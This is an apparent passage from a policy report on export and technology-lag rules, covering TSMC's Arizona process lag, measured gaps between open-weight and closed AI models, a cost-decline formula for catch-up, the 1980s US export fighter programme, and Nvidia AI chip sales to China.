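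The government still approves TSMC's foreign investments one at a time. By September 2026 it had approved $44 billion of a planned $265 billion in Arizona, according to Focus Taiwan's *Economics Ministry approves US$44B in TSMC U.S. investments since 2020* (2026). N-1 guides these decisions in practice, and a premier and two ministers have backed it. N-2 looks more like one official's account of the policy than a settled change to it.

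### The lag in Arizona

TSMC's first Arizona plant has made 4-nanometre chips since late 2024, according to the City of Phoenix. The second should start volume production of 3-nanometre chips in the second half of 2027, as GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026) reported. TSMC brought that date forward from 2028 because American customers asked it to hurry, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

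According to TrendForce, the third plant is for chips made with TSMC's 2-nanometre and 1.6-nanometre (A16) processes. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reported that equipment would go into the second plant in late 2026 and the third in September 2027. If the third plant takes as long as the second to go from equipment installation to production, it will start production in the second half of 2028. *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that TSMC broke ground on a fifth plant on December 4, 2026, and said the Phoenix site would also support its 1.4-nanometre (A14) process.

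In Taiwan, TSMC began making 2-nanometre chips in the last quarter of 2025. It expected to start A16 in the second half of 2026 and A14 in the second half of 2028. TechNews' *魏哲家曝先進製程進度！A14 於 2028 年量產，A13 與 A12 接棒 2029 年登場* (2026) listed A13 and A12 for 2029. The table compares the two schedules.

| Arizona plant | Process | Start in Arizona | Newest in Taiwan at that time | Generations behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
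| First | 4 nm | late 2024 | 3 nm | 1 |
| Second | 3 nm | second half of 2027 | A16 | 1 or 2 |
| Third | 2 nm | second half of 2028 (estimate) | A14 | 1 or 2 |
| Later plants | A14 | no date | A13 and A12 from 2029 | 0, 1 or 2 |

The delay varies more in years than in generations. TSMC started 3-nanometre production in Taiwan at the end of 2022, so Arizona will get that process nearly five years after Taiwan. It should get the 2-nanometre process only about three years after Taiwan. A possible plant in Texas would start making 2-nanometre or better chips in 2031, roughly six years after Taiwan.

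### What counts as a generation

Some counts in the table are uncertain because TSMC releases new processes between its larger steps. Kuo treated A16 as a generation when he said that TSMC could make 2-nanometre chips abroad once A16 was running in Taiwan. But TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, has described A14 as the second generation of the company's newest transistor design, according to Focus Taiwan (2026). The 2-nanometre process introduced that design, so by Wei's description A16 is a variant within the first generation.

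GAO's 28 percent test supports Wei's count when applied to the labels. Going from 2 to 1.4 nanometres is a 30 percent cut, while 2 to 1.6 is only 20 percent and 1.4 to 1.3 is 7 percent. But the labels no longer measure any actual part of the chip, so the test measures only the size of the steps between the company's labels.

The next table gives the earliest date on which each version of the rule would let TSMC use a process in Arizona, assuming the company keeps to its schedule in Taiwan.

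| Process | What counts as a generation | Under N-1 | Under N-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 nm | every named process | late 2026 | second half of 2028 |
| 2 nm | larger steps only | second half of 2028 | no announced date |
| A14 | every named process | 2029 | 2029 |
| A14 | larger steps only | no announced date | no announced date |

Counting A16 as a generation lets 2-nanometre production start abroad about two years sooner under N-1. The effect is even greater for A14. If A13 and A12 both count, TSMC could make A14 abroad under either rule in 2029, because two new generations would arrive that year. If neither counts, A14 must stay in Taiwan until TSMC produces a successor with larger improvements. There is no evidence that TSMC chose its names with the rule in mind, but a company that wanted to expand abroad could shorten the lag by giving more of its improvements their own names.

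How a government counts generations also determines whether the rule delays anything. If every named process counts as a generation, N-1 would allow 2-nanometre production in Arizona well before the third plant is likely to be ready, so construction speed would set the lag. If only larger steps count, N-2 would hold the same plant back for years. A government that wants a predictable lag should list the permitted processes by name, or define a generation by a minimum improvement in density or speed, measured by someone other than the manufacturer.

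### One producer or several allies

Enforcement is much easier for Taiwan than it was for the United States in 1998. The leading manufacturer, TSMC, is a Taiwanese company that needs permission to invest abroad, and no ally can sell its newest process to Arizona instead. American customers can buy advanced chips from Intel or Samsung, but neither company can undercut Taiwan's rule the way Aixtron undercut the American refusal.

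Because Taiwan is the main producer, the pressure also falls mostly on its government. President Trump said TSMC could avoid high tariffs by investing in the United States. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) credited a January 2026 trade deal for the company's expansion that July. Fortune (2026) reported that TSMC said the additional plants would make chips at 2 nanometres and below. Taiwan can still refuse to approve the plants, but it relies on the United States more than any other country for its defence, so its lag is more likely to shrink through concessions than through leaks.

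A lag that depends on allies has the opposite weakness, because every country with a comparable product must agree that the buyer is dangerous, and the lag can be no longer than the least worried supplier will accept. The American controls of 2022 had better prospects than the earlier practice partly because few companies could make the most advanced lithography machines, so Washington had to persuade only a few governments. A lag in AI models would likewise be easier to agree on if fewer countries had a developer near the frontier.

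### Short, long and open-ended distances

A short lag of about one generation keeps the buyer as a customer. In 2006, when advanced foreign equipment was fairly easy to get, Chinese chipmakers spent about $1.6 billion on foreign equipment and only $56 million on domestic equipment. Allies also lose fewer sales, so they have less reason to abandon the controls. A short lag suits Taiwan, which wants to remain the place where customers must go for the best chips and needs only a one-generation lead to do so. But a one-generation lag leaves no margin for error, because skilled engineers can close it by tuning their machines, and a manufacturer can close it in name only by renaming a process.

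A longer lag leaves a margin for error. Suppose a government wants a real gap of two generations. If buyers can push their equipment one generation beyond its rating, and officials learn of progress one generation late, the written rule has to require four. A longer lag also loses more sales and gives the buyer a stronger incentive to develop its own equipment. Chinese purchases of domestic equipment more than doubled between 2003 and 2006, even under loose controls.

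An open-ended lead avoids arguments over node names and guards against unforeseen military uses. It makes most sense when no level of the technology is safe to sell and the few suppliers agree to hold it back. But it offers those held back no prospect of later access, which gives them a strong reason to invest in substitutes. It also has no built-in end, so a government that chooses it for AI should at least set a date to check whether the controls are widening the lead or it would have grown without them.

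## Estimating how long a lead in AI lasts without a rule

If a rival developer would publish an equally good model after six months, a twelve-month or three-year lag rule would delay people's access to that capability by only six months. An official should therefore estimate how long a lead would last without a rule before choosing the length of the required lag.

Most published measurements from 2026 put the natural lag for AI models at four to eight months. The latest figure for hacking skill is six to seven months.

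### The latest measurements

Most of the evidence comes from three organisations that compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose weights the developer keeps private. Epoch AI, a research group, combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test significance, it re-estimated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted an open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the resamples.

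The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how well AI models can hack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports results from 70 short tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level, and from simulated company networks that models had to break into without help. Breaking into the main network takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert.

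The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) estimates a model's ability from which tasks it solves and how hard they are, then looks for the American model with the closest result. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers hacking, software, science and mathematics. It names the matching models but doesn't give the gap in months, so the table estimates the gap from their release dates.

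| Source | Date | What the tests cover | Model behind the frontier | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January–May 2026 | general ability | best open-weight model each day | 4 |
| CAISI | April 2026 | general ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | general ability | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| AISI | July 2026 | hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |

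Epoch AI has published two newer results. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applied a hacking version of the index to GLM-5.3, the next model from the Chinese company Z.ai. *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months on a September test of visual reasoning, in which models interpret photos of half-built furniture.

These figures also serve as estimates of China's lag behind the United States, because the leading open-weight models are Chinese. In late November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that export controls and a crackdown on distillation could leave Chinese models up to nine months behind.

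Earlier estimates show no steady trend. In October 2025 Epoch AI put the average gap since January 2023 at three months, one month less than its 2026 figure. In December 2025 AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the gap at four to eight months, using other organisations' data. But AISI's own hacking tests had found gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025, so by that measure the gap has narrowed.

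### Why the estimates differ

Even for a single model, GLM-5.2, the estimates range from about three months to almost seven. The lowest is from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), which used a different general index and found that GLM-5.2 matched a closed model only 3.4 months older.

One reason is that developers can train their models to do well on public tests. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on the public ones but eight to ten months behind on the ones with private questions. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, which would put it at most two months behind. On a software test that CAISI wrote itself, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which was already four months old.

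Easy tests also hide differences between models. GLM-5.2 scores almost as well as Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger Anthropic model, on CAISI's mathematics tests. On one of them, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6 percent and Mythos Preview scored 99.5 percent. On a private test of translating programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

The estimated lag also depends on how catching up is defined. Epoch AI's estimate rises from four months to six if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. In Epoch's table, the Chinese model Kimi K2.6, from April 2026, scored 151.6, just above OpenAI's GPT-5 of August 2025 (150.0) and below Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025 (153.5). Kimi K2.6 had therefore caught up with a model eight months old, but the frontier had passed its level only five months earlier. Both figures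 are correct, but the five-month figure is better for a lag rule because it measures how long the leaders had been ahead of that level.

The timing of the measurement has a smaller effect. AISI and CAISI measure the gap when a new open model comes out, which is when the gap is smallest. Epoch AI averages over every day, including the weeks just before the next open model arrives. If open developers caught up in jumps two months apart, the daily average would be about a month longer than the gap on release day.

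Defenders who overestimate the gap will be caught unprepared, so they should plan around the short estimates of about four months.

### When the best models are unreleased

All these measurements cover only models that testers can use, so they miss the time a company keeps a new model to itself before release. The real lead is the gap between the dates on which each side first had a capability. It equals the measured gap, plus the time the leader held its model back, minus the time the follower did. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic usually take months to release a model and Z.ai probably takes days. If the measured gap is six months, and the American company waits three months and the Chinese company one week, the real lead is nearly nine months.

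The right gap to use depends on the purpose of the rule. A government worried about a military rival should use the longer gap, since American agencies might use the model before its release. The shorter gap is better for a rule meant to give ordinary defenders time to prepare, because they can't start using the model until they get access.

The measured size of a lead depends on whether the frontier includes models that are not publicly available, such as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. CAISI tested models on ExploitBench, where they try to turn 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent, the publicly available GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent, and Mythos Preview scored 57 percent. GLM-5.2 was therefore 20 percentage points behind the public frontier and 36 points behind the best model CAISI tested.

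A lag rule can also distort the measurements used to judge it. If companies start holding back their best models, the best public models improve more slowly and followers seem to be catching up, even if the real gap has not changed. Regulators who want to know how long a lead would last without the rule need confidential access to unreleased models, or at least the dates when companies finished training them.

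### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Followers catch up mainly because the cost of reaching a given capability keeps falling. Chips do more computation for the same money, and researchers find training methods that need less computation. The cost of using a model of a given ability falls too. AISI compared two models on hacking tasks that both always solved. It paid $15.17 a task for Opus 4.6 and estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, which came out four months later. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less.

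A simple formula connects the falling cost of training to the natural lag. Suppose the leader spends C dollars to train the first model with some capability, and the cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of r each year. After t years it costs C/rᵗ. A follower who can spend only C/k gets there when

C/rᵗ = C/k, so rᵗ = k, and therefore lag = ln(k) / ln(r).

A leader who spends $300 million on a model spends 30 times the budget of a follower with $10 million (k = 30). If costs fall threefold a year (r = 3), the same model costs $100 million after one year, $33 million after two and $11 million after three. The follower can afford it after 3.1 years. If costs fall tenfold a year, the follower waits 1.5 years. Both rates are illustrative. The table shows how the lag changes with the follower's budget.

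| Leader's spending ÷ follower's (k) | Lag if r = 3 | Lag if r = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.0 years | 0.5 years |
| 10 | 2.1 years | 1.0 years |
| 30 | 3.1 years | 1.5 years |
| 100 | 4.2 years | 2.0 years |

The lag grows with the logarithm of k, so making training more expensive for a rival lengthens it only modestly. A chip export control that doubled a rival's costs would add between seven and eight months at r = 3 and less than four months at r = 10.

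The formula assumes that money is the only obstacle, that training takes no time, and that the follower's budget stays fixed. If the budget instead grows by a factor of g each year, the lag becomes ln(k) / ln(r × g). With k = 30, r = 3 and a budget that triples every year, the lag falls from 3.1 years to 1.5. The formula also assumes that the leader paid no more than necessary and that the follower learned nothing from the leader's work, both of which are doubtful.

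### Testing the formula

For some models, Epoch AI's tables give the estimated training computation, which can stand in for cost. The next table pairs closed models with later open models that had similar scores and compares the actual delay for each pair with the formula's prediction.

| Closed model | Open model with a similar score | k | Actual lag | Predicted, r = 3 | Predicted, r = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
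| GPT-4 (June 2023) | Mixtral 8x22B (April 2024) | 9 | 10 months | 24 months | 12 months |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 8 | 3 months | 23 months | 11 months |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (January 2026) | 11 | 6 months | 27 months | 13 months |

With r = 10, the formula is close for the oldest pair but predicts two to four times the actual lag for the other two. With r = 3, it predicts lags that are far too long for all three. Falling costs alone could explain the DeepSeek result only if training became about 4,000 times cheaper every year, which is not believable.

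A better explanation is that followers need less computation than the leader from the start. They can read published research, see which kinds of model worked, and avoid repeating the leader's failed experiments. They may also use distillation. With r = 10, the two newer pairs fit if an open developer needed only a fifth to a quarter of the leader's computation from the first day. The leaders may also have used more computation than those scores required.

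This test is rough because Epoch AI labels the computation figures for GPT-5 and Mixtral as speculative, the scores have error margins of several points, and an earlier closed model may have reached the same level first. But the errors would have to be very large to make the formula fit at r = 3. Policymakers should estimate the natural lag from measured gaps and use the formula to judge how changes in budgets or chip prices would affect it.

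### Followers catch up with old capabilities while leaders reach new ones

Cheaper training helps the leader as well as the followers. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, distinguish two effects of greater efficiency. The access effect is that a given level of performance takes less investment, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given investment buys higher performance, so the developers who spend the most can improve their models further. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) earlier described the same two effects for more efficient use of training data.

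Pilz, Heim and Brown illustrate this with three developers with different budgets and one capability, which the biggest spender reaches first. By the time the second developer can afford it, the leader already has a much better model. If the three can spend $300 million, $30 million and $3 million, and the cost of a given capability falls tenfold a year, the second developer gets the capability after one year and the third after two. After those two years, the leader's $300 million buys a model that would have cost $30 billion at the start. The followers eventually reach every capability, but they never catch up with the leader unless their budgets grow faster.

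The largest developers will therefore usually be the first to discover a dangerous capability, and others will take some time to reach it. This delay is the adaptation buffer Toner describes. It also means that blocking a follower from today's frontier won't stop it from acquiring older capabilities it can already afford.

Open-weight models shorten this sequence. If the second developer publishes its weights, the third has the capability after one year instead of two, and so does everyone else who can pay to run the model. The natural lag for a criminal group or a small country therefore depends on how soon the best-funded developer willing to publish its weights catches up, and hardly at all on the group's or country's own training budget.

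### Dangerous skills can spread faster or slower than general ability

A skill can spread quickly if developers have commercial reasons to teach it. Companies compete to sell models that write software, and a model that is good at finding bugs is also useful for exploiting them. A computer can easily check whether an exploit works, so developers can train models on huge numbers of attempts without human graders. This may be why CAISI found GLM-5.2 only about four months behind in hacking but six months behind overall.

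Attackers also do not need a reliable model. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 on the 32-step network attack. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* reports that it succeeded in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, although real networks have defenders who might notice the failures.

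Other skills spread more slowly because they require a long chain of steps, and a model that fails at the last step is of little use. AISI found that GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks but almost seven months behind on the simulated network. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, well above GLM-5.2, but never achieved the most serious result, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. In biology, a developer can slow the spread further by leaving dangerous material out of the training data, and a user still needs a laboratory.

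These slower skills can appear suddenly when a model manages the last step. In September 2026, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without help, five months after Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview could. They work with Anthropic, which sells closed models and has a commercial interest in warnings about open ones. But Epoch AI got a similar result in October, when GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each.

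## Selling a weaker version abroad: fighter aircraft and AI chips

A government can build a lag into a product by letting companies sell foreigners only a weaker version of their best design. The United States tried this with fighter aircraft around 1980 and with AI chips from 2022. No foreign air force placed a firm order for the weaker fighters, largely because the US government kept agreeing to sell the better ones. Chinese companies did buy the weaker chips, until first the US government and then the Chinese government restricted the trade.

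### A fighter for export only

In May 1977 President Carter announced that the United States would sell arms abroad only when a sale clearly served its own security. Under this policy, companies could no longer develop or significantly modify an advanced weapon solely for export, or sell a new weapon before US forces were using it (Kelly, *The Export Fighter Program*, 1986).

The policy was a problem for Northrop, which made a cheap light fighter called the F-5. Northrop and its foreign licensees had built about 2,300 of them, and the company expected demand for another 2,500 to 3,000 fighters over the next 15 years. It designed a nearly new aircraft, with a new engine and electronics, but called it the F-5G so that it would count as an update of an existing export.

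Meanwhile the administration kept making exceptions for the best American fighters, including F-15s and F-16s for Israel and F-15s for Japan. In January 1980 it tried to offer other buyers a weaker aircraft by allowing companies to develop an "intermediate" fighter for export, according to Blose's *US Arms Transfer Policy and the F-X*. The aircraft had to fall between the F-5E, the current export model, and front-line American fighters in cost and performance. It also had to have a limited range and be difficult for buyers to upgrade without US approval. Manufacturers had to pay for development themselves (Nautilus Institute, 2012).

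Northrop entered the F-5G, later renamed the F-20. General Dynamics entered the F-16/79, a version of its F-16 with an older, weaker engine. The table uses figures that Kelly took from a standard aircraft directory. The thrust-to-weight ratio affects how well an aircraft climbs and accelerates.

| | F-5E | F-20 | F-16/79 | F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thrust-to-weight ratio | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
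| Maximum external load (pounds) | 7,000 | 7,000 | 15,200 | 20,450 |
| Combat radius (nautical miles) | 120–650 | 300–360 | about 400 | 500 |

The F-20 had about 80 percent of the F-16's thrust-to-weight ratio but could carry only a third as much. The F-16/79 could carry more than the F-20 but was more sluggish. Either would have been a substantial improvement for an air force flying F-5Es.

### Why the export fighters failed

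In July 1981 the Reagan administration began considering sales of front-line fighters case by case, according to Vintage Aviation News' *Grounded Dreams*. That autumn it agreed to sell Pakistan 40 F-16s, because Soviet troops had invaded neighbouring Afghanistan. Clement Zablocki, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, called Pakistan an exception and wanted to reserve the F-16 for the United States and NATO.

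Other governments saw no reason to accept a weaker fighter than Pakistan's. Venezuela tested the F-16/79 and then asked for the F-16. Jordan turned down the F-5G in 1982, and South Korea and Thailand got approval for F-16s. Washington had cleared 42 countries to buy an export fighter, but by May 1986 none had placed a firm order. Northrop cancelled the F-20 later that year. 19FortyFive's *F-20 Tigershark Fighter Has a Message for the F-16* reports that the company had spent $1.2 billion on it.

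The F-20's price did little to attract buyers. Northrop offered it to the US Air Force for $15 million, only $4 million less than an F-16. Buyers of the F-16 could also share spare parts and training with the Americans, who did not fly the F-20. General Dynamics had little reason to promote the F-16/79, since a customer who rejected it might buy the more expensive F-16 instead. Kelly suspected that the F-16/79 served mainly as a "stalking horse" for the standard model, but had no direct evidence.

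Each exception also made the next refusal harder. A government that accepted the weaker aircraft after its neighbour got an F-16 would be accepting a lower place among America's friends. Kelly recommended publishing the grounds for exceptions at the start, such as a sudden threat that the export fighter could not meet in time. Pakistan would have qualified on that ground, but Venezuela would not. Published grounds would not have stopped buyers from turning to rival sellers, though. Carter's officials had approved F-16 sales partly to keep allies from going to suppliers such as France, and a refusal creates no lag if the buyer can get a comparable aircraft elsewhere.

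Northrop had counted on Taiwan to buy about 150 F-5Gs, but both Carter and Reagan refused to allow the sale, to protect relations with Beijing. Taiwan then developed its own light fighter, the Ching-Kuo, as Hush-Kit's *F-20 versus Lavi* (2021) recounts. Washington agreed to sell Taiwan F-16s in 1992, after a decade, but by then its refusal had helped create another fighter manufacturer.

### Weaker chips for China

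In October 2022, the United States replaced its two-generation lag with stricter controls that barred sales to China of Nvidia's two best AI chips. These were the A100 and the newly released H100, according to *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). The controls applied to chips that exceeded limits on both calculating speed and how fast a chip exchanges data with others.

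Nvidia therefore needed to reduce only one of the two. The A800 and H800, its versions for China, calculated as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second, compared with 600 for the A100 and 900 for the H100. Slow links matter most when developers train a model on thousands of chips at once, and good engineers can reduce how much data the chips need to exchange. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this with about 2,000 H800s. In a January 2026 letter reported by MeriTalk, Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, said that DeepSeek had reached "frontier AI capabilities" this way with extensive technical support from Nvidia.

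In October 2023 the Commerce Department changed the limits to cover both chips. Nvidia responded with the H20, which calculated about 85 percent more slowly than the H100 but had faster memory. A chip running a finished model repeatedly reads the model's weights from memory, so memory speed often determines how quickly it can answer. The H20 was therefore good for running models but poor for training them. *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, calls the H20's specifications comparable to the H100's, which is fair for memory but badly wrong for calculating speed.

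ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* reports that the Trump administration banned the H20 chip in April 2025, reversed the ban in July, and issued licences in August after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 percent of the revenue.

The next table compares the chips with the best ones that Nvidia and Huawei, China's leading AI chipmaker, had at the time. Speeds are in trillions of 16-bit operations per second. They are based on the manufacturers' published figures, except the speed of Huawei's 910B, which is an outside estimate.

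| Chip for China | Speed | Nvidia's best | Huawei's best | Speed relative to Nvidia's best | Speed relative to Huawei's best | Memory speed relative to Nvidia's best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A800, late 2022 | 312 | H100 (989) | 910B (about 320) | 32% | 98% | 60% |
| H800, 2023 | 989 | H100 (989) | 910B (about 320) | 100% | 310% | 100% |
| H20, early 2024 | 148 | H100 (989) | 910B (about 320) | 15% | 46% | 119% |
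| H20, August 2025 | 148 | B200 (2,250) | 910C (800) | 7% | 19% | 50% |
| H200, January 2026 | 989 | B200 (2,250) | 910C (800) | 44% | 124% | 60% |

The H800 had no lag in calculating speed. The H20 calculated more slowly than Huawei's chips, but its memory was 25 percent faster than the 910C's. Moolenaar argued in the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining US AI Advantage in Nvidia China Review* that the H20 far surpassed anything China could make at a relevant scale. He had a good case for running models, especially since Huawei could not make many chips, but for training, the table is evidence against his claim.

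### The H200 decision

On December 8, 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, in return for a 25 percent fee, according to JD Supra. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the policy into effect in January, replacing a presumption of denial for such licences with case-by-case review.

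To qualify, a chip must have a total processing performance below 21,000 and a memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Total processing performance is a chip's speed multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with, so the H200 scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. Its memory runs at 4,800 gigabytes per second. A chip 30 percent faster in both respects would still be within the limits. A qualifying chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out, which stops Nvidia from designing a new chip just under the limits, as it did with the H20.

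The seller must certify that there is enough supply for American customers and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Shipments of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of that chip's sales to US customers. The buyer must screen its own customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026). Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) notes that the easier review covers only exports from the United States. A chip made in Taiwan must therefore go through an American laboratory on its way to China.

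Because the limits are fixed numbers, the lag grows whenever Nvidia improves its best chip. The Rubin chips, which followed the B200's generation in 2026, left the H200 two generations behind. Rubin's memory runs at about 22,000 gigabytes per second, so within a year the H200 went from 60 percent of the best chip's memory speed to 22 percent.

### Beijing's own limits

China was slow to accept the offer. Days after Trump's announcement in December 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said that Beijing was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). By July 2026 Washington had licensed more buyers, but deliveries were still negligible, according to *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026).

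The first chips arrived in August, when Beijing began to approve imports case by case. ByteDance and Tencent took deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that US licences were understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most had to stay outside the mainland. Many were meant for Hong Kong, which did not have enough electricity to run them.

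Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China that month, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. It then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips there in its third quarter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reported that on November 17 the interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told analysts the company was no longer shipping these chips to China. Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive earlier that month, returned six days later and defended sales to China before Congress in early December. The US rule still allows the H200 sales that Nvidia halted in November.

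Chinese companies could buy only what both governments allowed. For most of 2026, Beijing's limit was tighter, so loosening the American rule barely changed the actual lag.

### Four ways to set the limit

Officials can tie the limit to the best American chip, the best Chinese chip, the calendar, or the total amount of computing power in China. The table shows how each approach would have worked in January 2026.

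| Limit | What raises it | What China could have bought |
|---|---|---|
| Half the speed of the best US chip | American progress | H200 |
| 110 percent of the best chip China makes in volume | Chinese progress | nothing faster than 880, or 352 if only the 910B counts |
| 12 months after release | time | B200 |
| A share of US computing power | growth of US computing power | any chip, until China reaches the cap |

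In an August 2025 letter published by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), Moolenaar objected that tying the limit to American chips lets Chinese AI speed up whenever those chips improve, even if China's own chipmakers make no progress. He proposed a "rolling technical threshold", under which companies could sell China only chips marginally better than those it makes at commercial scale. Officials would reset the threshold each year based on an intelligence assessment, using processing performance, performance density, memory speed and the speed of links between chips.

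Moolenaar's SCALE Act, introduced in April 2026, sets the margin at 10 percent, according to Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar proposes semiconductor controls for exports to China*. A Chinese chip counts once its production meets a quarter of China's annual demand. This is a version of the foreign availability test, and its advantage is that the buyer gains little it could not get at home.

It is hard to judge what China can make. The Commerce Department expected Huawei to produce at most 200,000 AI chips in 2025, which would meet a quarter of demand only if Chinese companies wanted no more than 800,000. Moolenaar himself doubted that China could make the 910C at scale, and cited evidence that Huawei's flagship chip had really come from Taiwan and South Korea (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Moolenaar*, 2025). Counting the 910C as a chip China can make at scale changes the limit by a factor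 of 2.5. If the 10 percent margin applied to each measure separately, even the H20 would exceed the limit, because its memory is 25 percent faster than the 910C's.

ITIF prefers a waiting period. American chipmakers would wait 6 or 12 months after releasing a chip before accepting Chinese orders, and could never sell to companies on US security lists. This is by far the easiest rule to apply, and Nvidia would no longer need to make special chips for China. But Nvidia releases a new generation roughly every two years, so even with a 12-month wait, China could order its best chip for about half the time before the next one comes out. The B200 began shipping around the end of 2024, so under this rule Chinese companies could have ordered it at about the time Washington approved the H200, which is less than half as fast. The proposal suits a government that mainly wants its own companies to get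 new chips first.

### Whether sales keep China dependent

Huang argues that selling chips to China keeps Chinese companies dependent on American technology and that bans push Chinese rivals to improve, according to ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). ITIF adds that the revenue pays for American research and that every sale denies Chinese chipmakers a chance to grow.

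Taiwan's fighter programme shows that refusals can encourage substitutes. But China was already trying to replace foreign chips before the 2022 controls. Rasser and Wolf accepted that the controls would add to this effort, but noted that China had fallen well short of the targets it set in 2015. Lost Nvidia sales can also help Huawei only to the extent that it can make more chips, and Western limits on chipmaking equipment hold its output down. ITIF itself considers those equipment controls a far more effective way to slow China than a blanket ban on chips.

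The revenue argument is weak at present. Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales to China were about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue it reported that quarter. Huang has valued China's AI market at $50 billion a year. If Nvidia won all of it, those sales would equal about 12 percent of its data-centre revenue at the current annual rate.

Dependence also requires the buyer's government to accept it. In 2026 Beijing let in some H200s while Chinese chips took over the home market, so Chinese companies gained computing power without abandoning domestic suppliers. Washington's policy changes also made dependence less attractive, since a customer who suddenly lost access to the H20 in April 2025 has good reason to keep a second supplier. A steady policy might have worked better, but even ITIF calls it unrealistic to expect China to stay dependent forever.

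### Many old chips for a few new ones

A limit on each chip does not limit how many a buyer can combine, the same weakness that clustering exposed in the computer export limits. Moolenaar calls the danger "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips". If a new chip has speed P, an old one has speed p, and a group of old chips does useful work for a fraction e of the time, replacing one new chip takes

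n = P / (p × e).

If no time is lost to communication, 2.3 H200s match one B200. If slow communication wastes a fifth of the time (e = 0.8), it takes 2.8 H200s. Replacing one B200 with H20s takes at least 15 of them. A buyer who uses 2.3 H200s in place of one B200 also needs about 60 percent more power.

The substitution works best when the work divides easily, as when a company answers millions of separate requests or runs many copies of a model. It works less well for training the largest models, though DeepSeek's results with the H800 suggest that skill can make up for much of the difference. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, Nvidia's $2.4 billion of sales would be 80,000 H200s, with about half the total computing speed of all the AI chips Huawei could make in 2025, even if all of those were 910Cs. For a country so short of chips, the number sold matters at least as much as how old their design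 is.

Moolenaar's letter therefore paired the rolling threshold with a cap that would hold China's total AI computing power to 10 percent of America's. Under the SCALE Act, officials would presume denial of export licenses once China's total exceeded 5 percent of the US hardware base. If the United States had the equivalent of 10 million chips and China had 600,000, the 10 percent cap would leave room for 400,000 more, while China would already be over the 5 percent limit. As China's industry grows, better Chinese chips would raise the threshold and allow more powerful exports, while greater Chinese output would use up the cap and leave less room for them.

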